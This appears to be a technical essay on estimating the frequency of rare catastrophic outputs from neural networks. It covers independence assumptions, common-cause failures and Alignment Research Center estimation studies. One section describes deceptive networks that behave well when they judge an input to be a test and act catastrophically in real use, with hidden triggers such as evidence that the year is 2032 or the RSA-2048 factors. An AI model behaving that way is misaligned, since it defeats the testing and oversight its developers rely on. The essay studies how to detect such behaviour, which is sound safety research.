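They rejected accuracy as a definition of a good estimator partly for these reasons, but they call the arbitrary choice of Q perhaps its greatest limitation. They want an estimate to depend on what someone knows about the quantity being estimated, and accuracy makes the estimate depend on which other quantities are in Q. This is the reference class problem again, with Q as the class. In 2024 they still thought some formal version of unpredictable errors ought to hold, but had none to propose.

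### Calibration for a single network

Calibration also requires a collection of estimates. One network has one output frequency, and a single estimate of it can be close or far off, but there is no rate at which that estimate turns out right.

We could measure calibration over the network's inputs by stating a probability of catastrophic output for each input, then checking whether inputs with a stated probability of 1% lead to catastrophe 1% of the time. This is a valid meaning of calibration for one fixed network, but checking a stated probability of 10⁻⁶ takes millions of runs, which the estimate was meant to avoid. This definition also has a strange consequence for Neyman's functions. A probability of 1/(2N) for every input is perfectly calibrated over the whole class of functions but not for any function in it, since each function's true frequency is either zero or 1/N.

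Other quantities in the same network are easier to check. Someone could state 90% intervals for the overlaps of thousands of pairs of activations, count the overlaps, and see whether nine in ten fall inside their intervals. A good score would be evidence for the method, but it wouldn't settle the case of one catastrophic combination, as with the products of frequencies in the last section.

For rare events, an estimate that keeps drifting one way as arguments come in is only weak evidence of a bad estimator. In the example where someone checks half the inputs of f, the estimate correctly falls three times out of four. A good estimator would normally produce a long series of small reductions while the search finds nothing, but a bad estimator that has overlooked a connection between two activations could produce the same series.

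Christiano and colleagues consider a much larger collection, all mathematical sentences, in an appendix to their 2022 paper. There are at most 2ᵏ sentences that take k bits to write down. If a calibrated estimator gives each of them a probability below 2⁻ᵏ, we should expect at most one of them to be true. So a true k-bit sentence should very rarely get a probability far below 2⁻ᵏ. This avoids choosing a reference class, but it barely constrains estimates about large networks. A sentence about a particular network has to contain its weights or a recipe for producing them. If that takes a billion bits, the limit is around 2 to the power of minus one billion, and an estimator could give a true statement about the network a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ and still be far above the limit.

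## Multiplying small frequencies to estimate the risk of a catastrophe

A figure like 10⁻¹⁸ usually comes from multiplication, because nobody can draw enough inputs to count events that rare. In the three-condition example, it is the product of three frequencies of 10⁻⁶. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives a more extreme example. Suppose a catastrophe detector turns each proposed action into a list of numbers and flags the action if it is too large in 20 particular directions at once. Suppose also that for each direction someone finds a feature (a recognisable pattern of activations inside the network) that makes actions large in that direction. If each feature is active on one input in a hundred, multiplying the frequencies gives (1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰.

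The Center explains the source of the independence only in the first example. It stipulates there that we understand the network and the input distribution well enough to know that the three conditions are independent. In the second example, it presumes independence and multiplies the twenty frequencies.

The stipulation that the three conditions are independent is demanding. The product would be wrong if any single cause produced all three and appeared on much more than 10⁻¹⁸ of the inputs, so knowing that they are independent requires knowing that no such cause exists. The Center does not expect a person to know this. It imagines an algorithm producing the estimate from an explanation that is written in a formal language and may be as large and unreadable as the network. People who receive the figure of 10⁻¹⁸ might then be unable to examine the grounds for it themselves.

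### A shared cause on one input in a billion

Suppose one input in a billion contains a damaged file that drives many activations to extreme values, which makes all three conditions hold. On every other input, each condition still holds one time in a million, independently of the others.

| | No damaged files | Damaged file on 10⁻⁹ of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of each condition | 1.000 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.001 × 10⁻⁶ |
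| Product of the three frequencies | 1.000 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 1.003 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| True joint frequency | 10⁻¹⁸ | about 10⁻⁹ |
| Chance of a joint hit in 3 million draws | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 0.3% |

The separate frequencies rise by only 0.1%, but catastrophe becomes a billion times more frequent. The three million draws used to estimate the product would almost certainly not reveal this. Measuring the separate frequencies more precisely is a slow way to detect it, because reducing the standard error of a frequency of 10⁻⁶ to 0.1% of its value takes about 10¹² draws. Checking all three conditions on every input is faster, but it still takes 3 × 10⁹ draws to have a 95% chance of seeing an input that meets all three.

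The product is off by less when a cause affects only some of the conditions. If the file triggered two of them, the third would still have to hold by chance, and the joint frequency would be about 10⁻¹⁵, a thousand times the product.

With twenty features, even a weak correlation can make the estimate far too low. Suppose that 1% of inputs are about some topic on which each feature is active 2% of the time, and that the features are slightly less active elsewhere, so their overall frequencies stay at 1%. Any two features are then active together about 1% more often than the product of their frequencies implies. For a single pair, this difference would be as large as the standard error only after about 10⁸ draws. But all twenty features are active together about 10,000 times more often than the product implies, because doubling twenty frequencies multiplies their product by about a million,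 and this happens on 1% of inputs.

If we assume nothing about independence, the bounds from the three-input circuit allow a joint frequency of up to 10⁻⁶ for the three conditions and up to 1/100 for the twenty features. The figure of 10⁻¹⁸ comes from multiplying three measured frequencies of about 10⁻⁶ and assuming the conditions are independent, so it is a mistake to report it as a measured failure rate. Sampling error is a smaller problem than this assumption. One hit in a million draws is compatible with a frequency as high as 5.6 × 10⁻⁶, and three frequencies of that size multiply to 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁶. A failure of independence could raise the joint frequency by another ten orders of magnitude.

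Multiplication needs no assumption of independence if the later frequencies are conditional on the earlier ones:

P(1 and 2 and 3) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2).

In the example with the damaged file, this is about 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ × 1 = 10⁻⁹, which is correct. Assuming independence causes the largest error in the last factor, but the error in the second is enough to reveal the problem. Among inputs that meet the first condition, one in a thousand also meets the second, instead of the one in a million expected under independence. A few thousand inputs that meet the first condition would show this, but collecting each one from D takes about a million draws, so the total is again a few billion.

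Methods that steer the sampling can reduce the number of runs needed. Eshra and colleagues concentrate their runs on progressively more severe behaviour while tracking its probability under their prompt distribution, and they report estimates from as few as 200 runs. Such a method must still sample the damaged file to count it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that finding one failure is not the same as estimating its probability. Even if only 10⁻¹⁸ of 10⁴⁷ equally likely prompts are catastrophic, there are 10²⁹ catastrophic prompts that a search could find.

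If a joint hit turned up among random draws, however, anyone who saw it should reject the product as an estimate, because if the product were right, the chance of seeing a joint hit in three million draws would be 3 × 10⁻¹². A purely mechanistic estimator would not reject it by itself because, like the gambler in the Liouville example, it does not generalize from the cases it has checked to the rest. In an example from the Alignment Research Center, the output is 1 on all hundred inputs checked, and the estimator still estimates the average over all 2ⁿ inputs as 100/2ⁿ. A person deciding whether to use that network should treat those hundred outputs as evidence about the other inputs.

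### Doubt about the mechanism

Now suppose that nobody knows whether any input has the effect of the damaged file, and someone puts the probability of such a cause at 1%. Their expected value for p is

0.99 × 10⁻¹⁸ + 0.01 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 10⁻¹¹.

This is ten million times the product, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that independence fails. For the product to contribute at least half of the expected value, the probability of a shared cause would have to be no more than one in a billion. Failing to notice a shared cause hardly justifies that much confidence that there is none.

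Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, make the same argument about scientific estimates of disaster. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument behind an estimate is sound. A report that calculates a probability gives P(X | A), while the reader wants

P(X) = P(X | A)P(A) + P(X | not A)P(not A).

In their example, a report puts the probability of catastrophe at 10⁻⁹. If the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument would leave a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe, the total probability of catastrophe is just over 10⁻⁶. They think the chance of a flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. They cite a statistical estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would face retraction if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers never face retraction.

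Their main example is particle accelerators. One analysis of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York put the chance of producing a dangerous form of matter below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year. The argument had around 30 steps, so an error rate of one in 10,000 per step would give it a 0.3% chance of containing a mistake. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw. The argument relied partly on the survival of the Earth and other bodies, but observers would find that their own planet had survived even in a universe where most planets did not. The earlier figure therefore had less support than people thought, but the flaw did not mean that the collider was dangerous, since Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected estimate was even lower, at under 10⁻¹² a year.

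*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, put the probability that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. The objection there is that the chance of the figure being wrong is far greater than the figure itself, and the same is true of the product of twenty feature frequencies.

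The estimate could also be too high, since the three conditions could exclude one another. But p can't fall below 0, so correcting that error would lower the estimate by at most 10⁻¹⁸, whereas correcting an error in the other direction could raise it to 10⁻⁶. Ord and colleagues make this argument about any estimate close to 0.

More seriously, both the 1% and the 10⁻⁹ are invented, and other choices could give any expected value up to 10⁻⁶. Ord and colleagues admit that the probability of disaster given a flawed argument is the hardest term to estimate, and they mostly ask what it would have to be for a risk to be acceptable. They also respond to the objection that their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, because nobody can completely rule out a disastrous result. They answer that if no plausible mechanism links the pencil to disaster, not dropping it is just as likely to be disastrous.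 By the same standard, someone who gives 1% to a shared cause should have a reason for it. The reason here is that the conditions all bear on the same harmful output, inside one network.

Even someone who thinks there is only a 10% chance that this reasoning applies would estimate the risk at about 10⁻¹², a million times the product of the frequencies.

A second argument for independence would reduce the doubt if its errors were unrelated to those of the first. In the black-hole case, physicists argued that such holes would quickly evaporate, that any that didn't would probably be unable to shed their electric charge, and that the survival of dense stars rules out the dangerous remaining cases. Each later argument addresses some of the cases that would remain if the previous one failed. Two ways of examining a network's weights may be less independent than these arguments, especially if both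 use only ordinary inputs, which never include the damaged file.

The expected value of 10⁻¹¹ averages over our uncertainty about p, which is about 10⁻⁹ if the shared cause exists (a 1% chance) and about 10⁻¹⁸ if it doesn't. It is easy to misread as a steady failure rate per input. Over 10¹⁰ inputs, a steady rate of 10⁻¹¹ would give a 9.5% chance of at least one catastrophe. The actual chance is about 1%, but if the shared cause exists we should expect ten catastrophes. Over 10¹² inputs, a steady rate would make a catastrophe practically certain, while the actual chance would still be about 1%. The two readings give the same results only for the chance of a catastrophe on the next input and the expected total number of catastrophes, as with the earlier pair of opinions about a frequency of 1/4.

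Three million draws without a joint hit also add little support for the product, 10⁻¹⁸. That result has a probability of 99.7% if the shared cause exists and practically 100% if it doesn't, so it lowers the probability of the shared cause only from 1% to 0.997%. Lowering it to one in a billion would take 1.6 × 10¹⁰ draws without a joint hit, and even those would provide little evidence about a cause that appears on one input in 10¹².

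### How engineers handle shared causes

Engineers who build redundant safety systems have the same problem. A nuclear plant may have three copies of a cooling system, called trains, any one of which is enough. If each train fails one in every thousand times it is needed, and the failures are independent, all three fail together one in every billion times. But a single wiring mistake or flood can disable all three, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

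British nuclear inspectors do not normally accept a figure of one in a billion. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014) generally limits claims about common-cause failure to one failure per 100,000 demands at best. The Office judges this to be the best figure that current data and methods can support for a simple system. For complex or novel systems, the limit may be one in 10,000 or one in 1,000, though an operator with exceptionally good data can argue for a better figure. The Office's 2026 draft of new guidance states more generally that the possibility of a common-cause failure, rather than the number of trains, limits the reliability of the whole system. To get past this limit, engineers use different designs, keep equipment physically apart and add separate safety measures.

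The regulator's reasoning applies to the three conditions, but its number doesn't, because the bound of 10⁻⁶ is already below one in 100,000. In the beta-factor model, the simplest engineering model, a fixed share of each component's failures comes from causes that disable all the components. The damaged file is an example with a share of 0.1%. Engineers can estimate this share from operating records, and *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) covers a related method that also explicitly accounts for the causes of the failures. The three conditions are rare and have no joint hits, so there is no record from which to estimate the share.

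Software researchers have a way to combine a failure rate with doubt about a program's structure while keeping the two distinct. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) consider two programs, A and B, that guard against the same hazard. A is ordinary software that presumably contains faults. B is so simple, and its designers have analysed it so thoroughly, that it may be perfect, meaning that it does not fail on any demand.

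Suppose A fails on one demand in 10,000 and there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect. If B is perfect, the two never fail together. If B is imperfect, at worst it fails whenever A does, so both fail on one demand in 10,000. The probability that both fail on the next demand is therefore at most 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶.

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) point out that this bound solves only the problem of related failures. An assessor's beliefs about the two programs may also be related. For example, learning that A fails more often than expected might also make the assessor less confident that B is perfect. Multiplying the two average figures would then give too low a result.

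The same reasoning would work for a network if someone had a strong argument that two of the three conditions can never hold together. If there were a 1% chance that the argument is wrong, the probability of a catastrophe on the next input would be at most 0.01 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁸, provided that the 10⁻⁶ would still hold if the argument were wrong. The 10⁻⁸ is still a degree of belief, because p is 0 if the argument is right and could be as high as 10⁻⁶ if it is wrong.

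### Correlations among real prompts

The weights might at least contain some trace of a damaged file, since they determine how the network reacts to it. In his 2025 essay *Low Probability Estimation*, former ARC researcher David Matolcsi describes a case where even a complete understanding of the weights would not be enough to estimate the risk. A language model behaves catastrophically if a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. In a test with 10,000 prompts, each property appears only twice. If the properties are independent, all three should occur together with frequency (2/10,000)³ = 8 × 10⁻¹².

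People who write extremely unkind prompts may well be less careful about the truth. If one in ten of the extremely unkind prompts also had the other two properties, the joint frequency would be 2 × 10⁻⁵, or 2.5 million times the product. A test with 10,000 prompts would still have an 82% chance of containing no prompt with all three properties. Nobody could find this correlation by studying the network, because it comes from the people who write the prompts.

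The Alignment Research Center's first example avoids this by stipulating that we understand D as well as M. For prompts from real users, no one has a formula for D. The Center suggests producing structured inputs with a generative model, which turns random numbers into realistic prompts. One could replace the users with this generator and treat it and the network as one larger network. Any correlation between unkindness and untruth in the generated prompts would then come from the generator's weights, where an estimator might find it. But the estimate would apply to the generator's prompts, and real users might combine the two properties more or less often than the generator does.

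Matolcsi has another example, in which each prompt is ten words picked at random from an English dictionary, so the distribution of prompts is fully specified. The problem is to estimate the probability that ChatGPT responds with at least a hundred words and ends with "I want to kill you". Matolcsi doesn't see how anyone could reliably add up the probabilities of all the unlikely stories that end this way. If ChatGPT can also search the web while it writes, the answer depends on what is on the internet, and so again on the outside world.

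### A number to reduce in training

Matolcsi therefore distinguishes two uses for these estimates. The first is in a safety case, an argument meant to show that a system is safe enough to use, where the estimate has to be close to the real frequency of catastrophe. The second is in training, where an attacker looks for input distributions on which the estimated probability of catastrophe is high, and the developer trains the network to lower the estimate. Matolcsi finds the second use more promising because the distributions don't have to match those in real use.

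In another talk from 2025, also called *Low Probability Estimation*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center gives an example of the second use. A network behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032. Fake newspaper articles that trigger the bad behaviour are hard to write, because the network may detect inconsistencies in them. An attacker could fill in the president's name and other details at random, in the hope that some of the articles work. Suppose the estimator identifies three neurons that check different details, and calculates that the bad behaviour would follow if all three fired together. It can flag this possibility even if nobody has an input that makes them all fire, and the developer can then select against it.

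An estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ serves this purpose about as well as one of 10⁻¹², as long as it reveals the mechanism. Hilton says such tiny probabilities are of interest mainly because they can rise greatly when the inputs change. For example, a network's inputs today almost never contain convincing evidence that the year is 2032, but in 2032 they may contain it every day.

Training against an inaccurate estimate can still lower the estimate without lowering the risk, a failure known as Goodharting that Matolcsi warns about. Suppose the developer trains against the product of the three frequencies and halves each of them on ordinary inputs, while the network reacts to damaged files as before. The product falls to an eighth of its former value, but the true frequency stays at about 10⁻⁹. Matolcsi also doubts that anyone can construct the distributions, because they have to be realistic and include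 a trigger that nobody can name.

A trigger based on RSA-2048 seems especially hard to include. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number, the product of two large primes that nobody has made public. A network could behave well until it sees the two primes, which it can check by multiplying them. Any distribution the developer can sample from gives the right primes an astronomically small probability, so the warning would be too small to distinguish from other errors. Hilton suggests that an estimator might accept a description of a distribution that nobody can sample from, such as all inputs that a given cryptographic function turns into a long string of zeros. According to Matolcsi, ARC accepts that the problem requires more sophisticated methods, and nobody has yet proposed a solution.

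### How accurate the estimate has to be

The Alignment Research Center has two replies to the objection that accurate estimates are infeasible. One is that an estimate only has to separate benign networks from deceptive ones, which are harmful networks that behave well when they classify their input as a test. Catastrophic actions are complicated, so a benign network is extremely unlikely to produce one by accident. A deceptive network produces them when it classifies its input as real use, and it will sometimes misclassify a test. Even if it makes that mistake very rarely, the Center expects it to behave catastrophically far more often than a benign network. An estimate could then be wrong by many orders of magnitude and still distinguish the two.

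The reply is convincing only if the estimator detects the decision to act. In the earlier example, twenty features are each active on 1% of inputs. In a benign network they might really be independent, with a joint frequency of 10⁻⁴⁰. In a deceptive network, a decision to cause harm could activate all twenty at once on one input in 10¹². This shared cause would hardly change the separate frequencies, so multiplying them would give 10⁻⁴⁰ for both networks. The estimator therefore doesn't need to produce an accurate number, but it does need to find the shared cause, which the presumption of independence leaves out. The Center seems to accept this, since it writes that we would only need to notice that there are conditions under which a network might deliberately act catastrophically.

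Detector errors can also make the comparison unreliable. If the detector wrongly flags harmless actions of a benign network on one input in 10¹⁰, those false alarms outnumber the deceptive network's real mistakes by a hundred to one. If a deceptive network can identify catastrophic actions that the detector can never recognise, it can take them and still look benign. The Center mentions both problems but gives them lower priority because it thinks the search for a good estimation method is more likely to fail.

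The second reply is that an estimate need only account for what the network itself has learned. If the network has learned a correlation between unkind and untrue prompts, that correlation should be somewhere in its weights, and a good estimator should find it. If the network hasn't learned the correlation, it can't be using it to plan anything. The Center extends this standard to the training process, arguing that whatever selected the network had the information needed to select it.

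Matolcsi calls the position reasonable but thinks it gives up most of the everyday uses. A developer might want to know how often a chatbot will turn hostile, as Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, did in 2023. The chatbot probably has no information about how often users will provoke it, so an estimator limited to the chatbot's information couldn't estimate that frequency either. If the chatbot controls critical infrastructure, an accidental failure matters as much as a planned one.

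Matolcsi also objects that it isn't clear what "knows" means here. It might refer to probabilities that training has somehow built into the weights, without the network using them in explicit reasoning. After a year at ARC, Matolcsi still couldn't explain what it would mean to know as much as the training process about the chance of a response ending in "I want to kill you".

Alternatively, it might refer to a probability that a deceptive network uses in planning, such as its estimate of the chance that its signal to act will ever come. This meaning is much clearer, and the probability would be very useful to extract. But extracting it means finding out what a network believes when it may conceal its beliefs, a problem ARC was already studying under the name "eliciting latent knowledge". Matolcsi sees no role there for methods that follow a distribution of inputs through the network. The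 belief would be present in the activations on the single input where the network makes its plan, and the network could hold it regardless of the signal's true frequency.

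## Estimation methods tested against counted frequencies

We can check an estimate based on a network's structure when the true frequency is large enough to count. Researchers run the network several billion times and count how often the event occurs, then compare the result with an estimate made using far less compute. Counting only works down to frequencies of about one in a billion, so this test cannot check estimates as small as 10⁻¹⁸. Two studies from the Alignment Research Center used this test, one on small trained language models and one on random networks.

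### Rare tokens in three small transformers

Wu and Hilton used transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, with one, two and four layers. For any prompt, each of these networks computes a score, called a logit, for each of 48,262 tokens. If the software always takes the token with the highest logit, one prompt gives one output token. The output frequency is then

p = P(token t has the highest logit), for x drawn from D,

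where t is some target token that the network rarely produces.

Wu and Hilton specified eight input distributions completely. One produces random hexadecimal digits, another random English words, and another a string of capitals after "He screamed:". In all eight, the tokens at different positions are independent. Wu and Hilton built this independence into each distribution D, so it doesn't have to be assumed. They developed their methods on four of the distributions and tried the other four only at the end, with similar results.

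To measure the true frequencies, the researchers ran each network on 2³² prompts (about 4.3 billion) from each distribution and counted the output tokens. For each setting, they then randomly picked 256 target tokens with counted frequencies between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, though two settings had fewer than 256 such tokens. The counts are rough at the low end of this range. A token at the bottom appeared about five times, which gives a standard error of about 45%, while one at the top appeared about 43,000 times.

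Each method had a budget of roughly 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs per target token. With that budget, the chance that a token appears at least once in ordinary sampling is 48% if its frequency is 10⁻⁵ and 0.7% if its frequency is 10⁻⁷.

### Reweighting the inputs

Importance sampling draws prompts from a different distribution, D′, that produces the target token more often, and then corrects for the change:

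p = the average of C(M(x)) × D(x)/D′(x), for x drawn from D′.

If one prompt in a million yields the token, and D′ makes each of those prompts 10,000 times more likely, then one draw in 100 from D′ is a hit. Each hit counts as 1/10,000, so the average is still one in a million, but a thousand draws give about ten hits instead of practically none. Kim and colleagues used the same idea for arithmetic problems.

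Wu and Hilton tried two ways of building D′. The first uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token at each position raises the target's logit on average, then makes the tokens that raise it more likely. It treats each position separately, so it misses effects that depend on combinations of tokens, such as a logit that is high only when the last two tokens are the same. The second takes a random walk through prompts, changing one token at a time and favouring prompts with a high target logit, so it can find these combinations.

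The first version treats positions as independent under D′, but this assumes nothing about the network. A bad choice of D′ makes the estimate noisier, but the factor D(x)/D′(x) still makes it right on average, as long as D′ can produce every prompt that yields the token. The random walk also has to estimate a scaling factor from its own samples, so it is only approximately right on average. The estimate comes entirely from counting outputs on real prompts.

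The method's drawback is that it returns zero if it finds no examples. Wu and Hilton themselves give SHA-256 as a counterexample. Nobody can find an input that produces a given output, but presuming independence immediately gives an estimate of how often that output occurs.

### Recombining activations

Quadratic Logit Decomposition is Wu and Hilton's attempt to do without examples. Just before the end, each network has a list of 512 activations, and one last matrix turns this list into the logits. The method works as follows:

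1. Run the network on n = 65,536 prompts from D and record the list of activations each time.
2. Shift and rescale the lists so that every direction in the 512-dimensional space has mean 0 and variance 1, and perpendicular directions are uncorrelated.
3. Choose one direction, and split each list into a part a along that direction and a remainder b.
4. Combine every a with every b, including those from different prompts, and report the share of combinations on which the target token wins.

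Recombining the n = 65,536 runs produces n² lists, again about 4.3 billion. Sorting the values of a avoids the need to go through the lists one by one. The n recorded lists are counted, but the last step is valid only if a and b are independent, which is presumed. Many of the recombined lists may never be produced by any prompt, which is the difficulty in Neyman's example.

Step 2 guarantees only that a and b are uncorrelated in the sample. For two activations that are 0 or 1, zero covariance is the same as independence, but for activations with many possible values it is weaker. Let a follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let b = a² − 1. Their covariance is 0 because a and −a give the same b, but a determines b completely. Suppose the target token wins when a is above 3 and b is above 8. Whenever a is above 3, b is above 8, so the true frequency is 0.00135. Recombining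 multiplies this by 0.0027, the frequency of b above 8, and gives 3.6 × 10⁻⁶, which is 370 times too low. If the token instead wins when a is above 2 and b is below 0, the true frequency is 0, but recombining gives 1.6%.

Recombining also helps only if both parts affect whether the token wins. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with two independent standard normal parts, a and b. If the token wins when a + b exceeds a high threshold, the method needs about 1/√p runs to get a positive estimate. If the token wins when a alone exceeds the threshold, b is irrelevant and the method needs about 1/p runs, as ordinary sampling does. They therefore choose the direction of the shortest rescaled list on which the target token wins, hoping that this one direction matters about as much as the other 511 together.

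### How close the estimates came

Squared error is useless for scoring such small numbers, since an estimate of 10⁻¹⁰ for a frequency of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ would look almost perfect. Wu and Hilton score an estimate q by the Itakura–Saito loss,

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

which depends only on the ratio of p to q and is 0 when they are equal. An estimate ten times too high costs 1.4, and one ten times too low costs 6.7. Someone who is uncertain about p minimises the expected loss by reporting the expected value of p.

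The loss is undefined for q = 0, which the methods often return. Wu and Hilton therefore pass each estimate x through a correction, axᶜ + b, and choose a, b and c to minimise the loss against the counted frequencies. To score one token, they fit the correction on the others. These are the average losses over the eight distributions:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
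| Normal curve fitted to the logit gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, token by token | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The best constant replaces ordinary sampling, which would almost always return zero. The normal curve, a simple baseline, treats the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit as normally distributed and extrapolates to the point where the target's logit is the highest.

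Importance sampling is clearly more accurate on average, and the decomposition beat both versions of it in only one of the 24 settings, Spanish text with one layer. Even the best methods are not very accurate. A loss of 1.48 corresponds to an estimate 11 times too high or about 4 times too low. For the decomposition on the four-layer model, the corresponding factors are 23 and 5.

When Wu and Hilton gave the decomposition many more than 65,536 runs, its loss fell and then levelled off, still above that of importance sampling. More runs reduce both sampling noise and the harm from an uneven split between a and b, so Wu and Hilton conclude that a poor independence assumption limits the method. This is the clearest measurement in either study of the error an assumption introduces, because it separates that error from the counting error.

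Importance sampling needs new runs for every target token, while the decomposition uses the same 65,536 runs for all 256 tokens. Importance sampling therefore takes 256 times as many runs to estimate every token's frequency, and the decomposition would do better in a comparison at equal total compute. The fitted correction makes every method look more accurate than it would be in practice, because it relies on counted frequencies for about 255 similar tokens. Someone estimating the frequency of a catastrophe would not have counted frequencies for 255 similarly frequent catastrophes to calibrate against.

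Each frequency in this study is for a single trained network, but the losses are averages over tokens. They show how far off a method tends to be for tokens from the same range in the same network, not how far off it is for any one token. The reference class problem arises again for an output with frequency 10⁻¹⁸, or one that takes a long conversation to produce, because someone would have to argue that it belongs with these tokens before applying the losses to it.

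### Following cumulants through a random network

Wu and colleagues made their estimates without counting. Their networks are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which each layer multiplies a list of n numbers by a matrix of weights and then replaces negative results with 0. The number n is the width. The weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with variance 2/n, and the inputs are independent standard normal numbers. The task is to estimate the mean of each output over the inputs for one given set of weights, which is a quenched average.

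The method describes the activations at each layer by their cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. The third-order cumulant of three activations is the average product of their deviations from their means. Higher-order cumulants are what remains of such averages after subtracting the part implied by lower orders. When activations are jointly normal, all cumulants from the third order up are 0.

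In the three-input circuit, z₁, z₃ and X are pairwise independent but never all 1. The product of their frequencies is 1/8, and adding their third-order cumulant, −1/8, gives the true joint frequency of 0.

Cumulant propagation, which Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2022, computes cumulants layer by layer. Multiplying by the weights requires no approximation, because a cumulant of weighted sums is a weighted sum of cumulants. At the nonlinear step, the algorithm expands the activation function in a series suited to normal distributions and computes the new cumulants from the old ones. The inputs are exactly normal, so the weighted sums in the first layer are too, and the result is exact for a network with a single hidden layer.

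From the second layer on, the sums are only roughly normal. The algorithm ignores all cumulants above a chosen order K, apart from a few summary totals, and leaves out small terms of the series. Presuming independence in the circuit meant setting an unknown covariance to 0. Here the algorithm computes the covariances from the weights and presumes that joint cumulants of more than K activations are 0.

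The central limit theorem suggests that the ignored terms are small in wide networks, but they can still matter in the tail. For example, the sum of 256 independent activations, each a standard normal number with negative values replaced by 0, has a third-order cumulant of about 0.10 when rescaled to variance 1. The sum is more than three standard deviations above its mean with a frequency of about 0.0020, while a normal curve with the same mean and variance gives 0.00135.

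Some small terms can safely be dropped when they involve different activations, but not when an activation is repeated. The covariance of two different activations is typically around 1/√n in a network of width n, so its square is around 1/n. The covariance of an activation with itself is its variance, which doesn't shrink as the network widens. Wu and colleagues therefore treat repeated activations separately. When they removed this refinement and a related one, the error stopped falling with width, and the method was no longer competitive with sampling.

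### Errors averaged over random weights

The theorems of Wu and colleagues concern the quantity

E_θ[(G(θ, ε) − E_x[M_θ(x)])²],

where G(θ, ε) is the algorithm's estimate for the network with weights θ and ε is the error allowed. This is a squared error averaged over networks. By Theorem 5.1, the algorithm can keep this quantity to the order of ε² in a time of order n²/ε², the same as sampling. Theorem 5.2 covers smaller errors, with ε² at most of order 1/n². A more compact way of storing the cumulants then reduces the time to the order of n/ε², which is n times faster.

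Both results hold as the width grows while the number of layers stays fixed, for activation functions that are polynomials. (Replacing negative numbers with 0 is not a polynomial, but Wu and colleagues expect the proofs to extend to it, and their experiments use it.)

For random weights, the theorems replace the presumption with a proof that the ignored cumulants are small on average. This holds because the weights are drawn independently, just as the average over random 3-SAT formulas was exact because of the coin tosses. The theorems guarantee less about any single network. At most 1% of random networks can have a squared error more than 100 times the average, but the theorems give no way to identify those networks. Someone could also construct weights for which the ignored terms are large, such as those of a network that computes the same scrambled function twice.

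One advantage of sampling is that its guarantee holds for each network separately, because its error comes from the random draws. The spread of the sampled outputs also shows roughly how large that error is. Cumulant propagation gives the same answer every time for the same weights, so its error on a given network is fixed and can't be estimated by repeating the calculation.

### Results at width 256

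To test the algorithms, Wu and colleagues estimated the true means from 2³⁴ samples (about 17 billion) and compared errors at equal numbers of arithmetic operations, averaging over five random networks per setting. At width 256, the faster versions had these results:

- with 2 hidden layers, a mean squared error about 1,000 times lower than sampling;
- with 4 hidden layers, between 10 and 100 times lower;
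- with 8 hidden layers, a higher error than sampling once K reached 4.

The method's error grows with depth because each layer's approximations feed into the next, whereas the error of sampling doesn't. Wu and colleagues conjecture that, with L hidden layers, the method's error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ. Going from 2 layers to 8 would then multiply the bound by 256 when K is 4. In narrow networks, tracking more cumulants can even make the estimate worse. The method's advantage over sampling is also smaller when measured by running time, because part of the code was inefficient, although it still beat sampling with 2 hidden layers.

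For rare events, they replaced the last nonlinear step with a threshold that returns 1 when its input exceeds 3, so that the mean output was a frequency. In this test, mentioned earlier, the method's relative error was still under 30% at a frequency of about two in a million, which is 100 times below 1/N (N = 5,695). The method was more accurate than the alternatives until the frequency was nearly 10,000 times below 1/N, or about two in a hundred million. At lower frequencies, no method did much better than guessing zero.

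One comparison method sampled the mean and variance of the threshold's input and extrapolated with a normal curve. It performed about as well as computing the mean and variance from the weights, so most of its error came from ignoring the higher cumulants. Adding a sampled third cumulant improved the estimates, and computing that cumulant from the weights improved them more. The test didn't include importance sampling, so it doesn't show that cumulant propagation would beat the best method from Wu and Hilton's study.

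The 30% figure also describes a group of networks. Wu and colleagues sorted networks into ranges by their true frequency and reported the root mean squared error within each range, so the estimate for an individual network can be off by considerably more.

### A public contest

*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026) invited the public to improve on these algorithms. Contestants write a program that takes the weights of a random MLP and estimates its mean outputs within a fixed number of operations. They may use any method, including sampling. AIcrowd, which hosts the contest, averages each program's score over many networks and uses new networks for the final ranking.

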